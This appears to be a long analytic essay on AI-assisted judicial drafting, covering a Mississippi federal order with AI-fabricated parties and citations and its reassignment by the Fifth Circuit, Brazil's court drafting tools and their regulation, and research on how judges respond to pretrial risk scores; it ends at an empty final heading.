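*5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties* (Robinson, 2026) reports the counts of false parties, phrases, declarations and colleges from the appeal court's opinion. Different kinds of error need different checks.

| Kind of error | In the order of 20 July | Ordinary review step |
|---|---|---|
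| Parties | Eleven plaintiffs who had never been in the case, and two officials listed as defendants in roles in which nobody had sued them | Compare the names with the complaint |
| Quotations from the statute | Four phrases, including "critical race theory", that the law does not contain | Search the text of the law |
| Declarations | Written statements from four people who appear nowhere in the record | Open each declaration on the docket |
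| Facts | Three colleges that had supposedly cancelled DEI programmes because of the law | Demand a page reference for each factual claim |
| Case law | A 1974 appeal ruling, *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*, that does not exist | Look up the citation |

A reviewer with the complaint, the law and the docket open could probably have checked the names, quotations and declarations within an hour. The claims about colleges take longer to check, because the reviewer has to search the whole record to confirm that nothing supports them. If the court required a page reference for every factual sentence, this would be easier, because a reviewer could quickly spot any sentence without one.

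Software that checks legal citations would have caught only the last kind of error. Most of the invented material was about the case itself, whereas the usual incident involves a lawyer citing fake precedents.

The fake precedent was nevertheless the error that remained. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Federal Judge's Order" "Lists Incorrect Parties," Includes "Wrong Quotes" and Nonexistent Cases* relays a report from the news site Mississippi Today, published within days of the replacement, that the corrected order still cited *Cousins*. Whoever corrected the order most likely worked through the state's list of complaints instead of rechecking the whole text. Wingate left the citation in place, and the appeal judges wrote that it came to light at their hearing on 31 August 2026, thirteen months after Mississippi Today had questioned it. The plaintiffs had no interest in undermining an order they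 had won. The state's lawyers did, but they had already found many other things to complain about.

### Wingate's account and the appeal court's reply

Wingate explained himself only after Senator Charles Grassley wrote to him on 6 October 2025, in the same round of letters that reached Judge Julien Neals in New Jersey. Wingate (2025) replied on 21 October that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI tool that searches the web and writes answers, "strictly as a foundational drafting assistant" to compile public information on the docket. He says the resulting early draft skipped the chambers' usual reviews and should never have been docketed. He adds that by "clerical" he had meant a failure to confirm certain information, not errors in "core legal reasoning". The parties therefore got their first official account of the AI use three months after the restraining order and two months after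 the injunction, through a letter to a court administrator.

Wingate's letter explains how the false statements became public, but it is less convincing about how they arose, since a summary of the docket should have listed the real plaintiffs. Perplexity may have taken phrases such as "critical race theory" from web pages about similar laws in other states, but Wingate does not describe the clerk's instructions. He also does not say who docketed the draft or whether he had read it.

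The judge's claim that the core reasoning was sound is hard to accept as stated. Irreparable harm was one of the four factors he had to weigh, and the order's evidence of it included invented closures of college programmes. It also included a claim that staff at Jackson State University had been told not to discuss gender theory, which the state's lawyers said had no support in the complaint or the record. A wrong name in a list of parties may be a clerical slip, but a judge who removes evidence of harm has to reconsider whether the remaining evidence is sufficient.

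The plaintiffs had filed real declarations with their request, and Wingate could have explained why those justified the order on their own. The appeal judges faulted him for not doing so. Hot Air's *Most Epic Benchslap Ever* (2026), a hostile commentary that quotes the opinion at length, reproduces their complaint that he "offered no explanation" for including material he now called irrelevant, or for keeping the order after that material was removed.

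The best evidence in Wingate's favour is that he reached the same result in the injunction without the invented facts, after hearing three live witnesses and finding them credible. But like Neals, who also ruled the same way twice, he may have been anchored to a result he had already published. At the hearing, according to Legal Tech Monitor (2026), Judge Jerry Smith asked the lawyers whether the judges could be confident that the false names and statements "didn't infect his ultimate reasoning", a question nobody could have answered from the documents.

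### What the Fifth Circuit decided about AI and about the law

On 22 October 2026 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, vacated the injunction and ordered that a different judge take over the case. Smith wrote the opinion and Judge Kurt Engelhardt joined it. The third judge, Catharina Haynes, agreed only with the final paragraph, which contains the orders. The panel was therefore unanimous about the result, but only two judges joined the harsh criticism of Wingate. The panel did not decide whether House Bill 1193 is constitutional.

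Much of the opinion criticises Wingate's legal analysis, and this criticism would apply even if the order had been drafted without AI. The plaintiffs had challenged provisions of the law as a whole, instead of waiting for the state to enforce them against somebody. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court set out two steps for free-speech challenges of that kind. The judge first works out everything the law covers, then compares the applications that would violate the Constitution with those that would not. The challengers win only if the unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh the rest.

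Wingate did neither step properly. He listed books, subjects and student groups that were "arguably on the chopping block" and faulted the state for not offering enough lawful applications, though he acknowledged that the state carried no burden. *Appeals Court Allows Mississippi Ban On DEI, Removes Judge Over AI Use* (Stieber, 2026) quotes the panel's reply that this "does not come close" to what *Moody* requires. Elsewhere in the injunction, Wingate treated an unsettled question about academic freedom as a reason to block the law, although the plaintiffs had to show that they would probably win.

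These mistakes would have been enough to overturn the injunction. The AI errors alone might not have been, because Wingate had by then removed the false parties and evidence, and only one nonexistent case carried over from the corrected order into the injunction. An appeal court would not normally overturn an injunction over one unnecessary citation. The AI errors instead hurt Wingate's ability to keep the case.

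Smith blurs this distinction when he writes that "perhaps, being charitable, its AI agent" had manipulated the law. Wingate has admitted AI use only for the first restraining order, and there is no public evidence that software wrote the injunction. One of the injunction's citations gives two different starting pages for the same Supreme Court case, the kind of slip people make when typing. The injunction's warning that the law "has a mouthful of sharp teeth" does not sound much like a chatbot either, though style is weak evidence. Smith's remark resembles the footnote in which his colleague Edith Jones wondered whether Judge Xavier Rodriguez had used AI in an election case.

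### The test for changing the judge

MyJoyOnline's *US appeals court considers reassigning case from judge over AI use* reports that the panel had told the lawyers in advance to address reassignment, "especially in light of the use of AI by the district court". Appeal courts usually return a case to the judge who made the mistake, who already knows the file. The Fifth Circuit has two tests for departing from that practice. Under the more lenient one, it can reassign a case if a reasonable observer might doubt the judge's impartiality. The panel began with the stricter test, which has three factors, and the National Law Review (2026) reproduces its analysis.

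The court first asks whether the judge would have substantial difficulty setting aside views or findings that turned out to be wrong. The panel thought Wingate would, because he had removed the hallucinated facts without explaining why the order should still stand. It added that, after such an embarrassment, he might be tempted to prove that his first view had been right. This is a prediction about one person's psychology, but a sensible one, and acting on it amounts to a legal remedy for anchoring.

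The next factor is whether reassigning the case would preserve the appearance of justice. The panel held that public esteem for the courts would suffer if the same judge ruled again on entirely different facts and law. The last factor is whether this benefit outweighs the waste of starting over. The panel considered the waste small, partly because it had already explained how the new judge should read the law.

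Under the first factor, Wingate's silence counted against him more than the use of Perplexity did. In discussing reassignment, the panel did not object to a clerk using AI for a first draft. If Wingate had kept the original order on the docket, listed what was false in it and explained why the remaining evidence was sufficient, the panel would have had less reason to expect him to defend his first view. It might still have reassigned the case because of his legal errors.

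The appeal judges could analyze the original order only because the state had attached it to a later motion. Wingate gave the same reason as Neals for removing it, that somebody might rely on a flawed draft, and wrote that the clerk's office would keep a copy. He also pointed out that the docket showed a replacement, but it did not show what he had replaced or why, and Smith called the court "lucky" to have the state's copy. In Argentina, the Esquel appeal chamber ordered a new judge because it could not tell what AI had written, whereas anyone who could find the original Mississippi order could see its false statements.

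### Law clerks and language models as drafters

Judges have long signed drafts written by 25-year-old clerks, so it is reasonable to ask why they should not sign drafts written by a language model.

Whether a clerk or an AI writes the draft, the judge signs reasoning he did not compose, and the draft may anchor him before he has formed his own view. Like an AI, a clerk can misread a statute, favour one side or leave out an awkward precedent. The losing party has no right to see the clerk's memo, just as the parties in Mississippi had no right to see the exchange with Perplexity. Anyone who objects to AI drafts solely because judges should write their own reasons has to object to clerks' drafts as well.

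But a judge can ask a clerk where something came from. If Wingate had asked which declaration mentioned the three colleges, a clerk who had written that sentence from the file would have given him a page number or admitted that there was none, while a chatbot might have made one up.

He can also ask how finished a draft is. A clerk's early draft is usually easy to recognize because it has gaps, notes in brackets and lines such as "find a case for this". If somebody docketed one by mistake, it would be embarrassing, but it would be unlikely to contain sworn statements from four people who may not exist. A language model fills the gaps, so its first draft looks like a final one. This makes the mistake more dangerous, but it also makes Wingate's explanation more believable, because a busy person could take such a draft for the finished order.

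Over a year, a judge learns which clerk is careless with dates and which one reads every exhibit, and he can check their work accordingly. A model's errors are harder to anticipate. It may be right about fifty parties and wrong about the next eleven, and the supplier can change it between cases. A clerk also has a career to protect. Wingate says he took "appropriate action" over the clerk's conduct, but he could do nothing comparable to the software.

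The Mississippi draft had both kinds of author, a clerk and an AI, which is worse than having either alone. Wingate presumably trusted his clerks because they had read the file. Once the clerk let Perplexity write the account of the case, the clerk was reviewing text with no particular memory of where each sentence came from, so questioning the clerk would have been much less useful. To the judge, nothing had changed, since the draft still came from a clerk he knew.

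The comparison therefore supports AI drafting only if someone can say where every factual statement came from, and chambers can stop meeting that condition without noticing. A clerk who uses a model for a first draft and then traces each sentence to the record meets it. To find out whether the clerk did so, a judge now has to ask which sentences the clerk wrote and what the clerk did to verify the rest.

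### Whether the new safeguards address the cause

Wingate wrote in his letter that he now requires a second law clerk to independently review every draft before it reaches him. Clerks must also print all cited cases from Westlaw and attach them to the final draft.

Printing cited cases is a good test for invented precedents, and it would have quickly exposed *Cousins*, which does not exist. Wingate says he adopted the measures "immediately", yet the corrected order cited *Cousins*, and so, in effect, did the injunction issued four weeks after the error-filled order. Either the measures came later than his letter implies or they did not cover text that an order adopts by reference. The letter, written three months after the newspaper's report, does not mention *Cousins*. It also twice gives the lawsuit's docket number as that of a 2021 case, though this error is harmless.

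The printed cases don't help catch the other four kinds of error. The second clerk could catch them by checking the draft against the complaint and the declarations. A review that only checks whether the draft makes sense and gets the law right may miss them, because invented declarations can seem plausible.

Adding another level of review also does not address the cause that Wingate names. By his account, his chambers already had several levels, and the draft skipped all of them. A barrier at the point of filing would help, such as a rule that the clerk's office accepts no order without the judge's signed confirmation that the reviews are complete. The bundle of printed cases could serve as a crude barrier of this kind, since a judge who insisted on seeing it before signing would notice if it were missing.

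Neither measure specifically addresses AI. Neals put a ban in writing and Rodriguez has staff clear each tool with him, but Wingate's letter gives no rule on whether his clerks may keep using Perplexity or must tell him when they do. The second clerk may therefore review a draft without knowing that software wrote it, and would then not know to distrust details that a human drafter would rarely get wrong, such as the plaintiffs' names.

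### Who can hold a federal judge to account

Lawyers who file invented citations can face fines and referral to the bar, as Robinson notes, but the Fifth Circuit imposed no sanction on Wingate. American federal judges hold office for life during good behaviour, so that they can rule against the government without fearing for their jobs. This protection leaves three ways to respond when a judge signs something false.

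An appeal corrects the ruling through a public, reasoned decision, and it was the only route that changed anything in this case. But the appeal against the injunction took 14 months. Parties ordinarily cannot appeal a temporary restraining order, so the order containing most of the fabrications could not have been reviewed directly. The appeal also depended on the losing party having lawyers who would notice that eleven plaintiffs did not exist and keep a copy of the evidence.

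The parties bear the burden of an appeal. After the ruling, the plaintiffs had several weeks to ask for a rehearing, and the law would take effect seven days after that deadline passed or the court refused, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Federal appeals court clears way for Mississippi schools to enforce DEI ban* (2026). Teachers who had nothing to do with the clerk's draft must now argue their case again before a different judge. They would probably have lost the injunction because of *Moody* anyway, but they might have learned that a year earlier if the judge had applied it.

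Under a federal statute of 1980, anyone may file a misconduct complaint against a judge with the chief judge of the circuit, who can dismiss it or appoint a committee of judges to investigate. Freedom Bunker's *Texas Federal Judge Told Lawyer He Was Intimidated By “Black Excellence* (2026), which relays Bloomberg Law's reporting, describes a pending case in the Fifth Circuit. It involves a lawyer's complaint about a district judge and a second complaint that the chief judge, Jennifer Elrod, identified on her own initiative. A committee is investigating and has warned the district judge that refusing to appear may itself be misconduct. Another judge has transferred the district judge's cases. The district judge denies the allegations, and there has been no decision on discipline.

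The judges who run this process can reprimand a colleague or temporarily stop giving him new cases, but they cannot remove him. The statute lets the chief judge dismiss complaints that directly concern the merits of a ruling, which keeps losing parties from using the process as a second appeal. A complaint about misreading *Moody* would fall under that exception. A complaint about docketing an order that nobody had checked, and then withholding the reason from the parties, would be stronger because it concerns how a judge runs his office. By late October 2026 there was no public sign of a complaint against Wingate, though such complaints usually stay confidential.

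Only Congress can remove a federal judge, by impeachment in the House of Representatives and conviction by two thirds of the Senate. NPR's *Three judges, three scandals and new scrutiny of judicial accountability* (2026) reports a recent attempt to remove an Atlanta judge over alleged sex in her chambers and a false denial to investigators. One badly drafted order is far less serious, and judges who feared impeachment over honest errors would be less independent.

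Congress can also ask judges for an explanation. Wingate refused to give the parties one in August, but he gave it to Grassley within 15 days of the senator's letter. Questions from a Republican committee chairman about an order against a Republican state's DEI law can look like pressure on a judge, but Grassley put similar questions to Neals about a shareholder lawsuit, where he had no obvious stake in the result. The parties should not have needed a senator to get an explanation. A rule requiring judges to state in the case file what they changed in a corrected order, and why, would have given them most of the same answers in July.

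## Drafting tools in Brazil's courts

Brazil's courts build their own drafting tools and connect them to the software judges use to handle their files, whereas the law clerk in Mississippi used a commercial AI tool for a draft. The courts do this mainly because of the volume of cases. According to judiciary statistics reported by Ferrari and colleagues, about 83.8 million cases were open across 91 courts in 2023, and only about 12% of disputes settle. By the same statistics, the average judge closes more than 2,000 cases a year, or about 8.6 final rulings per working day. Judges also have to rule on procedural requests along the way.

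Few of the AI projects in Brazil's courts draft documents. Itabira Online, a regional news site, reported at least 140 projects in 2025, of which just over ten help to write documents. The systems already in use mainly find and group similar cases or classify documents. ASSIS, one of the exceptions, drafts decisions for state judges in Rio de Janeiro from the case file and earlier rulings. The two highest courts have their own tools, MARIA and Logos.

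### MARIA at the Supreme Federal Court

The Supreme Federal Court (STF), which decides constitutional questions, launched an AI drafting tool called MARIA in December 2024. Correio da Manhã (2024) reported that MARIA would begin with tasks such as drafting headnotes and case reports in appeals. A headnote (*ementa*) is the official summary that accompanies a judgment, and a case report recounts the dispute and its history before the reasoning begins.

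In *Inteligência artificial generativa e a redação de ementas no Supremo Tribunal Federal*, Burgos (2026) draws on an interview with the developer of MARIA's headnote function to describe how it works. After a justice writes an opinion, someone in chambers requests a headnote from within the court's case system. MARIA sends the opinion, some catalogue data and a fixed set of instructions to Gemini, Google's language model. The court chose Gemini mainly because Google agreed not to keep the data.

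The model returns a draft in a standard format covering the facts, the question in dispute, the reasons, the ruling, and the statutes and precedents cited. Staff and the justice then have to check and correct it. They cannot chat with the model, and its instructions are the same for every justice and every type of case.

The developers made the drafts long because they assumed that a reviewer can delete surplus text faster than she can add what is missing. That is probably true of the editing itself, but surplus sentences can be wrong, so she also has to check them before deciding whether to keep them.

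As in Shenzhen, the judge decides the result before the software writes. The reviewer also has only one document to compare with the draft. This is quick for a ten-page opinion, but Burgos complains that some STF opinions run to several hundred pages, many of them unnecessary. A clerk who did not work on such an opinion would have to read most of it to find what the headnote omits.

An error in a headnote does not change who won, but it can affect later cases because lawyers often cite the headnote instead of the judgment. The riskiest part is the thesis, a general proposition of law that other courts may follow. Burgos lists among his main findings that MARIA formulates theses unprompted. If MARIA adds a proposition that the justices never adopted and the reviewer misses it, judges elsewhere may apply it as the STF's view.

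MARIA's other functions are used before the justice decides. It drafts case reports, and in a *reclamação*, a complaint that another court or authority has disregarded the STF's rulings, it extracts information from the opening petition and retrieves precedents. Unlike a headnote, this output can influence the justice's decision.

### Logos at the Superior Court of Justice

The Superior Court of Justice (STJ), Brazil's highest court for non-constitutional questions of federal law, introduced Logos in February 2025. Ferrari and colleagues describe Logos as a tool that helps prepare draft rulings and assess cases, intended to make decisions faster and more uniform, especially in repetitive disputes. A draft ruling normally includes the reasons and a proposed result, so Logos can affect the decision much more than a MARIA headnote can. Ferrari and colleagues do not say which documents Logos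 reads or whether it records the judge's changes.

STJ's *Reunião da Comissão de Tecnologia da Informação, Inteligência Artificial e Segurança Cibernética* (2025), the minutes of a December committee meeting, reports growing use in chambers of an internal support platform, presumably Logos, but gives no figures. The committee also saw a new tool for organising each chambers' reference material. Justice Paulo Sérgio Domingues expected it to standardise drafts and reduce inconsistencies. If a chambers stores its past rulings in the tool and the drafting software draws on them, new drafts will repeat that chambers' positions, including any mistaken ones.

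### The rules in Resolution 615

The National Council of Justice (CNJ) supervises Brazil's courts and regulates their use of technology, but it has no authority over the STF. Its main rules on AI, in *Resolução Nº 615, de 11 de março de 2025* (2025), therefore do not formally bind the STF, which runs MARIA. Burgos nonetheless considers MARIA's human review consistent with them. The Ferrari article's lead author, federal judge Isabela Ferrari, belonged to the working group that drafted the resolution, so the article's favourable account of the rules comes partly from an insider.

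The resolution bans some systems and divides the rest into high and low risk. Ferrari and colleagues also mention a medium class, but the resolution does not include one. Courts may not use systems whose results a person cannot review or change, or systems that rank people by their behaviour or social situation to judge whether their claims or testimony are plausible. Each court classifies its own tools, and a national committee can reclassify them.

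| Duty | High-risk tools | Low-risk tools |
|---|---|---|
| Checks during use | Regular audits and continuous monitoring | Periodic monitoring and review |
| Automatic operating logs | Yes, where technically possible | Not among the specific duties |
| Assessment of effects on fundamental rights | Yes, with public conclusions | Only if the national committee orders one |

The bar association, prosecutors and public defenders can see the audit and monitoring reports, so lawyers can notice a fault that recurs across thousands of cases, which no single party could do.

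CNJ's *Anexo da Resolução Nº 615, de 11 de março de 2025* (2025) classifies assessing and weighing evidence in contested cases as high-risk, even if the software only supports the person doing it. The resolution lets judges use commercial chatbots to support their decisions but prohibits them for any high-risk purpose, so some support for drafting must be low-risk. On interpreting the law, Ferrari and colleagues say that judges may not ask generative AI what to decide, and that the final reasoning must be human in substance as well as form.

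A single draft can mix tasks from both classes. In the deposit claim, writing a paragraph on when the tenant sued and what she asked for is simple drafting support. Writing "The carpet was in good condition at the start of the tenancy" requires weighing evidence. Under the resolution, courts are to consider a tool's potential uses as well as its intended ones, which is a good reason to treat any tool that drafts whole trial judgments as high-risk.

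Judges should preferably use chatbots through access that their court provides and monitors. If the court has no AI system tailored to judicial work, they may take out a private subscription, on several conditions. They must complete training and report their use to the court. The supplier may not train its models on their data, and judges may not upload sealed documents unless they anonymise them or protect them equally well. The judge must review the output and remains fully responsible for the decision and the information in it. The review requirement appears in the rules on private subscriptions, but Burgos reads it as applying whenever courts use generative AI to support decisions.

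When generative AI helps to write a decision, the judge may choose whether to disclose this in the decision, so the parties may never learn of it. The court's internal system must still record the use automatically for statistics, monitoring and possible audits. The provision requires courts to log that AI helped, but does not require them to keep the draft or the judge's edits. Without the draft, an auditor cannot tell how much the judge changed.

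Courts could close that gap with little effort, at least for their own tools, by saving the first draft with the signed version. This would be harder for chatbots that judges subscribe to privately, because a court's system cannot automatically record what a judge types on her phone.

### What the courts and researchers have measured

The STF's AI team tracks response times, generation errors and text quality, but does not measure whether MARIA's headnotes are legally adequate. Staff report faults and the team rewrites MARIA's instructions, as the system does not learn automatically from reviewers' corrections.

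In October 2025, Burgos had MARIA write headnotes for 17 constitutional challenges that the STF had published between August and December 2024, just before the system's launch. He graded the unedited drafts and the published, human-written headnotes on ten criteria, using the justice's opinion as the reference for both. MARIA's drafts were about as faithful to the opinions as the human-written headnotes, and some were better. Their weaknesses were mainly in how they communicated the content. He found one factual hallucination in the 17 drafts.

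This is encouraging, but 17 cases are too few to estimate the error rate precisely. If they were a random sample, one hallucination would be compatible with a true rate from well below 1% to about 29%. The test also covered only headnotes, which the model generates from finished reasoning. Drafting a ruling from the parties' documents is harder, so the error rate could be much higher.

Burgos expects MARIA to save time by letting staff review drafts instead of writing them, but his ten criteria apply to the text and do not measure working time. The most striking time saving he cites is a reduction from 44 minutes to 5 seconds, from a study of VICTOR, an older STF tool. VICTOR sorts appeals by subject and does not draft decisions, so this figure is not evidence about drafting.

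The share of drafts that judges sign unchanged would be a useful statistic, but a high share could mean either that the drafts are good or that nobody reads them closely. A court could find out which by inserting known errors into a few drafts and counting how many the reviewers catch before anything is issued. Judges would probably dislike such a test, but it would measure human review directly.

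### How volume changes review

How drafting tools affect review depends on what courts do with the time saved. Suppose a judge used to issue 20 decisions a day and AI drafts raise this to 60. The time she has for each depends on how much of her day goes to decisions.

| Hours a day for decisions | Minutes each at 20 a day | Minutes each at 60 a day |
|---|---|---|
| Eight | 24 | 8 |
| Six | 18 | 6 |
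| Four | 12 | 4 |

Even with eight hours free of hearings, a judge would have only eight minutes per decision. At two minutes a page, she could read four pages, so she could not finish the six-page draft in the deposit claim, let alone find the tenant's message in the attachments.

This comparison makes the tools look slightly worse than they are, because the earlier 24 minutes included writing. If she spent 16 minutes writing and 8 reading the file, AI drafts leave the same 8 minutes for reading. But she now has to read the draft too. Even a short draft that takes 4 minutes to read would leave her 4 for the file, half as many as before.

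She also has more errors to catch. If one draft in 20 contained a serious mistake, 60 drafts a day would include about three. She would learn from the other 57 that checking rarely turns anything up, which encourages automation bias.

Supporters of drafting tools can reply that many of these cases are almost identical. Ferrari and colleagues quote a description of court files that run to hundreds of pages but usually differ in only a few details. If 50 of the 60 cases are the same and need three minutes each, they take 150 minutes of an eight-hour day. That leaves 33 minutes for each of the other ten, up from the 24 she had before. With drafting tools, a judge could therefore give difficult cases more attention, even at three times the volume.

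This only works if somebody sorts the cases correctly. Suppose that a group of 50 deposit claims in which the tenant signed the inventory also includes, by mistake, a claim in which the tenant didn't. The judge spends three minutes on that claim and works from a draft that assumes a signature. The STJ's AI unit told the December committee that its current tool for grouping similar cases had limitations, and that a new version would sort them more precisely. For repetitive cases, a sorting error may do more harm than a badly written draft, because the sorting determines which files the judge barely reads.

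Judges also relied on templates long before AI. In August 2025 the STJ confirmed that a judge may adopt passages from an earlier decision as her reasons, as long as she deals, even briefly, with relevant new questions in the case. But a template is easier to review than text from a language model. Once someone has checked its standard paragraphs, a judge mainly has to check the names, dates and amounts, and whether the template fits the case. A model may phrase the same reasoning differently each time, so a careful check of one draft gives little assurance about the next, even if the cases are identical. Burgos found that two of his cases had identical opinions but different headnotes.

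Courts could avoid this problem by having the model fill in only the details that vary and leave the approved paragraphs unchanged. Judges would still have to check that the approved reasons answer the arguments in the case, because Article 489 of Brazil's Code of Civil Procedure does not allow reasons that could justify any other decision. *O dever de fundamentação e o uso de inteligência artificial na redação*, a paper in the STJ's journal, proposes minimum rules to keep AI-assisted decisions compatible with Article 489.

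Argentina's Prometea is closer to a template than MARIA or Logos are. It drafts from fixed rules and past rulings, so a reviewer can check which rule produced a paragraph and test that rule on other cases. It is less flexible when a case does not fit its rules. A wrong rule will produce the same error every time, but the repetition also makes the error easier to trace and correct. Digital Watch does not link its figure of nearly 300% for Argentina to any particular tool, so the figure is not evidence about Prometea. Argentina has also tested generative AI. According to Pizarro Zúñiga, the pilot programme included analysing testimony and applying the law as well as drafting judgments. Brazil would treat at least the analysis of testimony as high-risk.

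Under Resolution 615, a judge who signs 60 decisions a day is as responsible for each of them as one who signs 20. The resolution sets no minimum time for review, and a judge might not control how many cases she is assigned. The CNJ monitors both courts' performance and their use of AI, so it could publish the number of AI-assisted decisions per judge per day alongside the total number of cases closed. A court where judges sign 60 such decisions a day would then have to explain how they review them.

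## Risk scores and the judges who receive them

Judges received risk scores long before they received AI drafts. Researchers know much more about how judges use the scores than about how they use the drafts, because they can compare each score with the decision that followed. American judges receive scores mainly at sentencing and at the first hearing after an arrest, when they decide whether to release the defendant before trial.

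### How a score is built

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which judges use at first hearings. The PSA uses nine factors, mainly from the arrestee's criminal record, and age is the only demographic one. Each factor has a weight calculated from past cases. The PSA produces two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new crime, and a yes-or-no flag for violent crime. A second formula combines these with local considerations, such as how much risk the county tolerates, and recommends either cash bail or release on a signed promise to return.

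Kentucky used a simpler points system between March 2011 and July 2013. According to the Minneapolis Fed, 0 to 5 points counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. A judge who sees only the word "moderate" does not know whether the defendant scored 6 or 13.

A clerk could calculate either score by hand, and a judge who doubts one can check the few facts behind it. COMPAS, a commercial tool, is harder to check. *Algorithms Can Be Used In Sentencing* (Today's General Counsel, 2016) describes it as a test of 137 questions on matters such as criminal history, employment, social life and beliefs, and reports that the company, Northpointe, will not reveal the formula.

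### What Loomis allowed

Eric Loomis received a six-year sentence in Wisconsin for trying to flee the police, after COMPAS rated him a high risk. He argued that the использование of a secret formula violated his right to due process. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court unanimously upheld the sentence. The opinion, which California Courts (2024) reproduces, lets a judge consider a COMPAS score within certain limits. The sentencing judge had explained that other, independent factors supported his use of Loomis's scores, so they were "not determinative". Midpage, a legal research service, adds that the report containing the score must warn judges about the secret formula, the state of its validation and concerns about bias.

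In separate opinions in *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote that a court may "consider" a risk score but not "rely" on it, and Justice Shirley Abrahamson wanted the judge to set out a meaningful process of reasoning on the record.

The law professor Christopher Slobogin doubted that judges could follow such instructions. He points out in Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* that, all else being equal, a high score makes the minimum sentence much less likely. He seems right. There would be no reason to show judges the scores if they never changed a sentence, and when a score does change one, it made the difference in that case. "Not determinative" can therefore only mean that the judge's other reasons would have been sufficient without the score. An appeal court can check that by reading the reasons, but it learns little from them about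 how the judge decided.

### The trial in Dane County

Imai and colleagues ran what they believe is the first real-world randomised trial of a risk score's effect on judges, in Dane County, Wisconsin. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, a court employee numbered cases in the order they arrived, and the clerk's office calculated the PSA for every one. The judge received a printout only if the case number was even. It showed the scores, the recommendation, and the criminal history and age they were based on. In every case, the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the incident and sometimes heard from the lawyers about the arrestee's job, family and record. The design assumes that arrestees did not know whether the judge had a printout.

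The published results cover the first 12 months of cases, with 1,891 arrestees. The judge required no cash from 705 of the 943 people whose cases came without the printout and 705 of the 948 whose cases came with it. The arrestees' later behaviour was also much the same. About 28% of those without a printout and 27% of those with one were accused of a new crime, and 29% and 30% respectively missed a court date.

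Imai and colleagues found hints that the printout made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter towards men with high scores. In the raw counts, the share of women released without cash bail was 79% without the printout and 84% with it, while the share of men fell from 74% to 72%. With only 400 women in the data, a gap of that size could easily be due to chance.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up study, helps explain the flat overall result. It compares each decision with the PSA's recommendation, even when the judge never saw the recommendation.

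| | No printout | Printout |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| No cash bail, against the recommendation | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Cash bail, against the recommendation | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| All cases with cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |

The printout influenced the judge, who agreed with its recommendation 5.6 percentage points more often after seeing it. Some of those changes were towards bail and others towards release, so they largely cancelled out in the total. Without the printout, the judge still matched the recommendation in 70% of cases. Anyone who looked only at the cases with printouts could mistake 75% agreement for deference, when most of it would have happened anyway.

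### Whether the score improved decisions

Ben-Michael and colleagues count two kinds of error: releasing somebody who then offends or misses court, and imposing cash bail on somebody who would have done neither. The second is hard to observe because nobody knows what a person given cash bail would have done if released without it.

Random assignment gets around this. Suppose that in each group of 100 arrestees the same number, perhaps 70, would behave if released. If the judge releases 55 of those 70 without the printout and 58 with it, then 15 in the first group and 12 in the second got unnecessary bail. The difference is three whatever the true number is. In the actual data, the judge moved towards the recommendations, but Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant difference in either kind of error.

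The trial had no group in which the score alone determined the decision, so the researchers calculated the best and worst results that the missing outcomes would allow. Even across that range, following the PSA every time would have led to more unnecessary cash bail than the judge's decisions did, particularly for non-white arrestees. Whether that makes the judge better depends on how one weighs the errors. For missed court dates, the data favour the judge if an unnecessary bail order counts at least 1.63 times as heavily as a wrong release. For violent crime, the threshold is only 0.35 times.

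These are interim results from about 40% of the trial's cases, and the design may understate the effect of a score. The same judge handled cases with and without printouts, and could have applied what the printouts emphasised to the odd-numbered cases, which had none. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) models a judge who responds more to recommendations the more often they appear, so a trial that shows them in half the cases might miss part of their effect in a court that shows them in every case. *Triage Score* (2026) uses data from a second trial of the PSA, in Utah, to try to improve the instrument.

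### How Kentucky's judges responded

Kentucky's judges already saw risk scores, and in June 2011 they also began to receive recommendations, but only for defendants below a certain score (Plausibly Exogenous, 2023, *Algorithmic Help*). *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Alex Albright, 2025) uses this change to separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the score. For defendants near the cut-off, a lenient recommendation increased lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40%.

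Albright's explanation is that a recommendation makes mistakes less damaging to the judge. If a judge releases a man who then robs a shop, the judge can say that the official tool advised it. Evidence from judicial elections fits this account. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* finds that just before the vote, judges up for re-election are much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions return to normal soon afterwards, with little change in misconduct.

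Kentucky's overall rate of release without bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the assessments became mandatory (The Intercept, 2020). By 2016 more than half of that gain had disappeared, according to Criminal Legal News, which also mentions legal changes that gave judges more leeway to ignore the tool. The state had replaced its points system in the meantime, so the decline does not clearly show that judges tired of the same advice.

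Even the initial rise may have freed few people. An American Constitution Society (2018) brief on Kentucky and Virginia found that reforms built on these tools had little to no effect on incarceration, although the tools recommended less incarceration for many defendants. This may be because some people released without bail would otherwise have paid it and gone home.

Criminal Legal News describes a 2019 study in which Kentucky judges were more likely to override a release recommendation for Black moderate-risk defendants than for white ones. The article credits the study to Megan Stevenson, a law professor, but the study appears to be Albright's. The judges seem to have read "moderate" as reassuring for white defendants and as a warning for Black ones. The PSA's formula leaves out race, but that would not prevent this disparity, which arises when judges decide whose scores to follow.

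Judges also differ widely in how often they follow release recommendations. In RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*, 15% of judges follow them less than 40% of the time, while 22% follow them more than 70% of the time. When judges depart from the recommendations, it is often because they give more weight to criminal history and the seriousness of the charge, which the tool has already taken into account.

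Overriding a score would be worthwhile if judges knew something relevant that the score left out. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2022) finds that 90% of the bail judges it studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of their overrides were no better than random. Both this finding and the seemingly opposite Dane County result can be true, because a score can rank people by risk better than a judge does and still come with recommendations to require bail in too many cases. The Dane County judge may also have been better than most.

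### From a number to a draft

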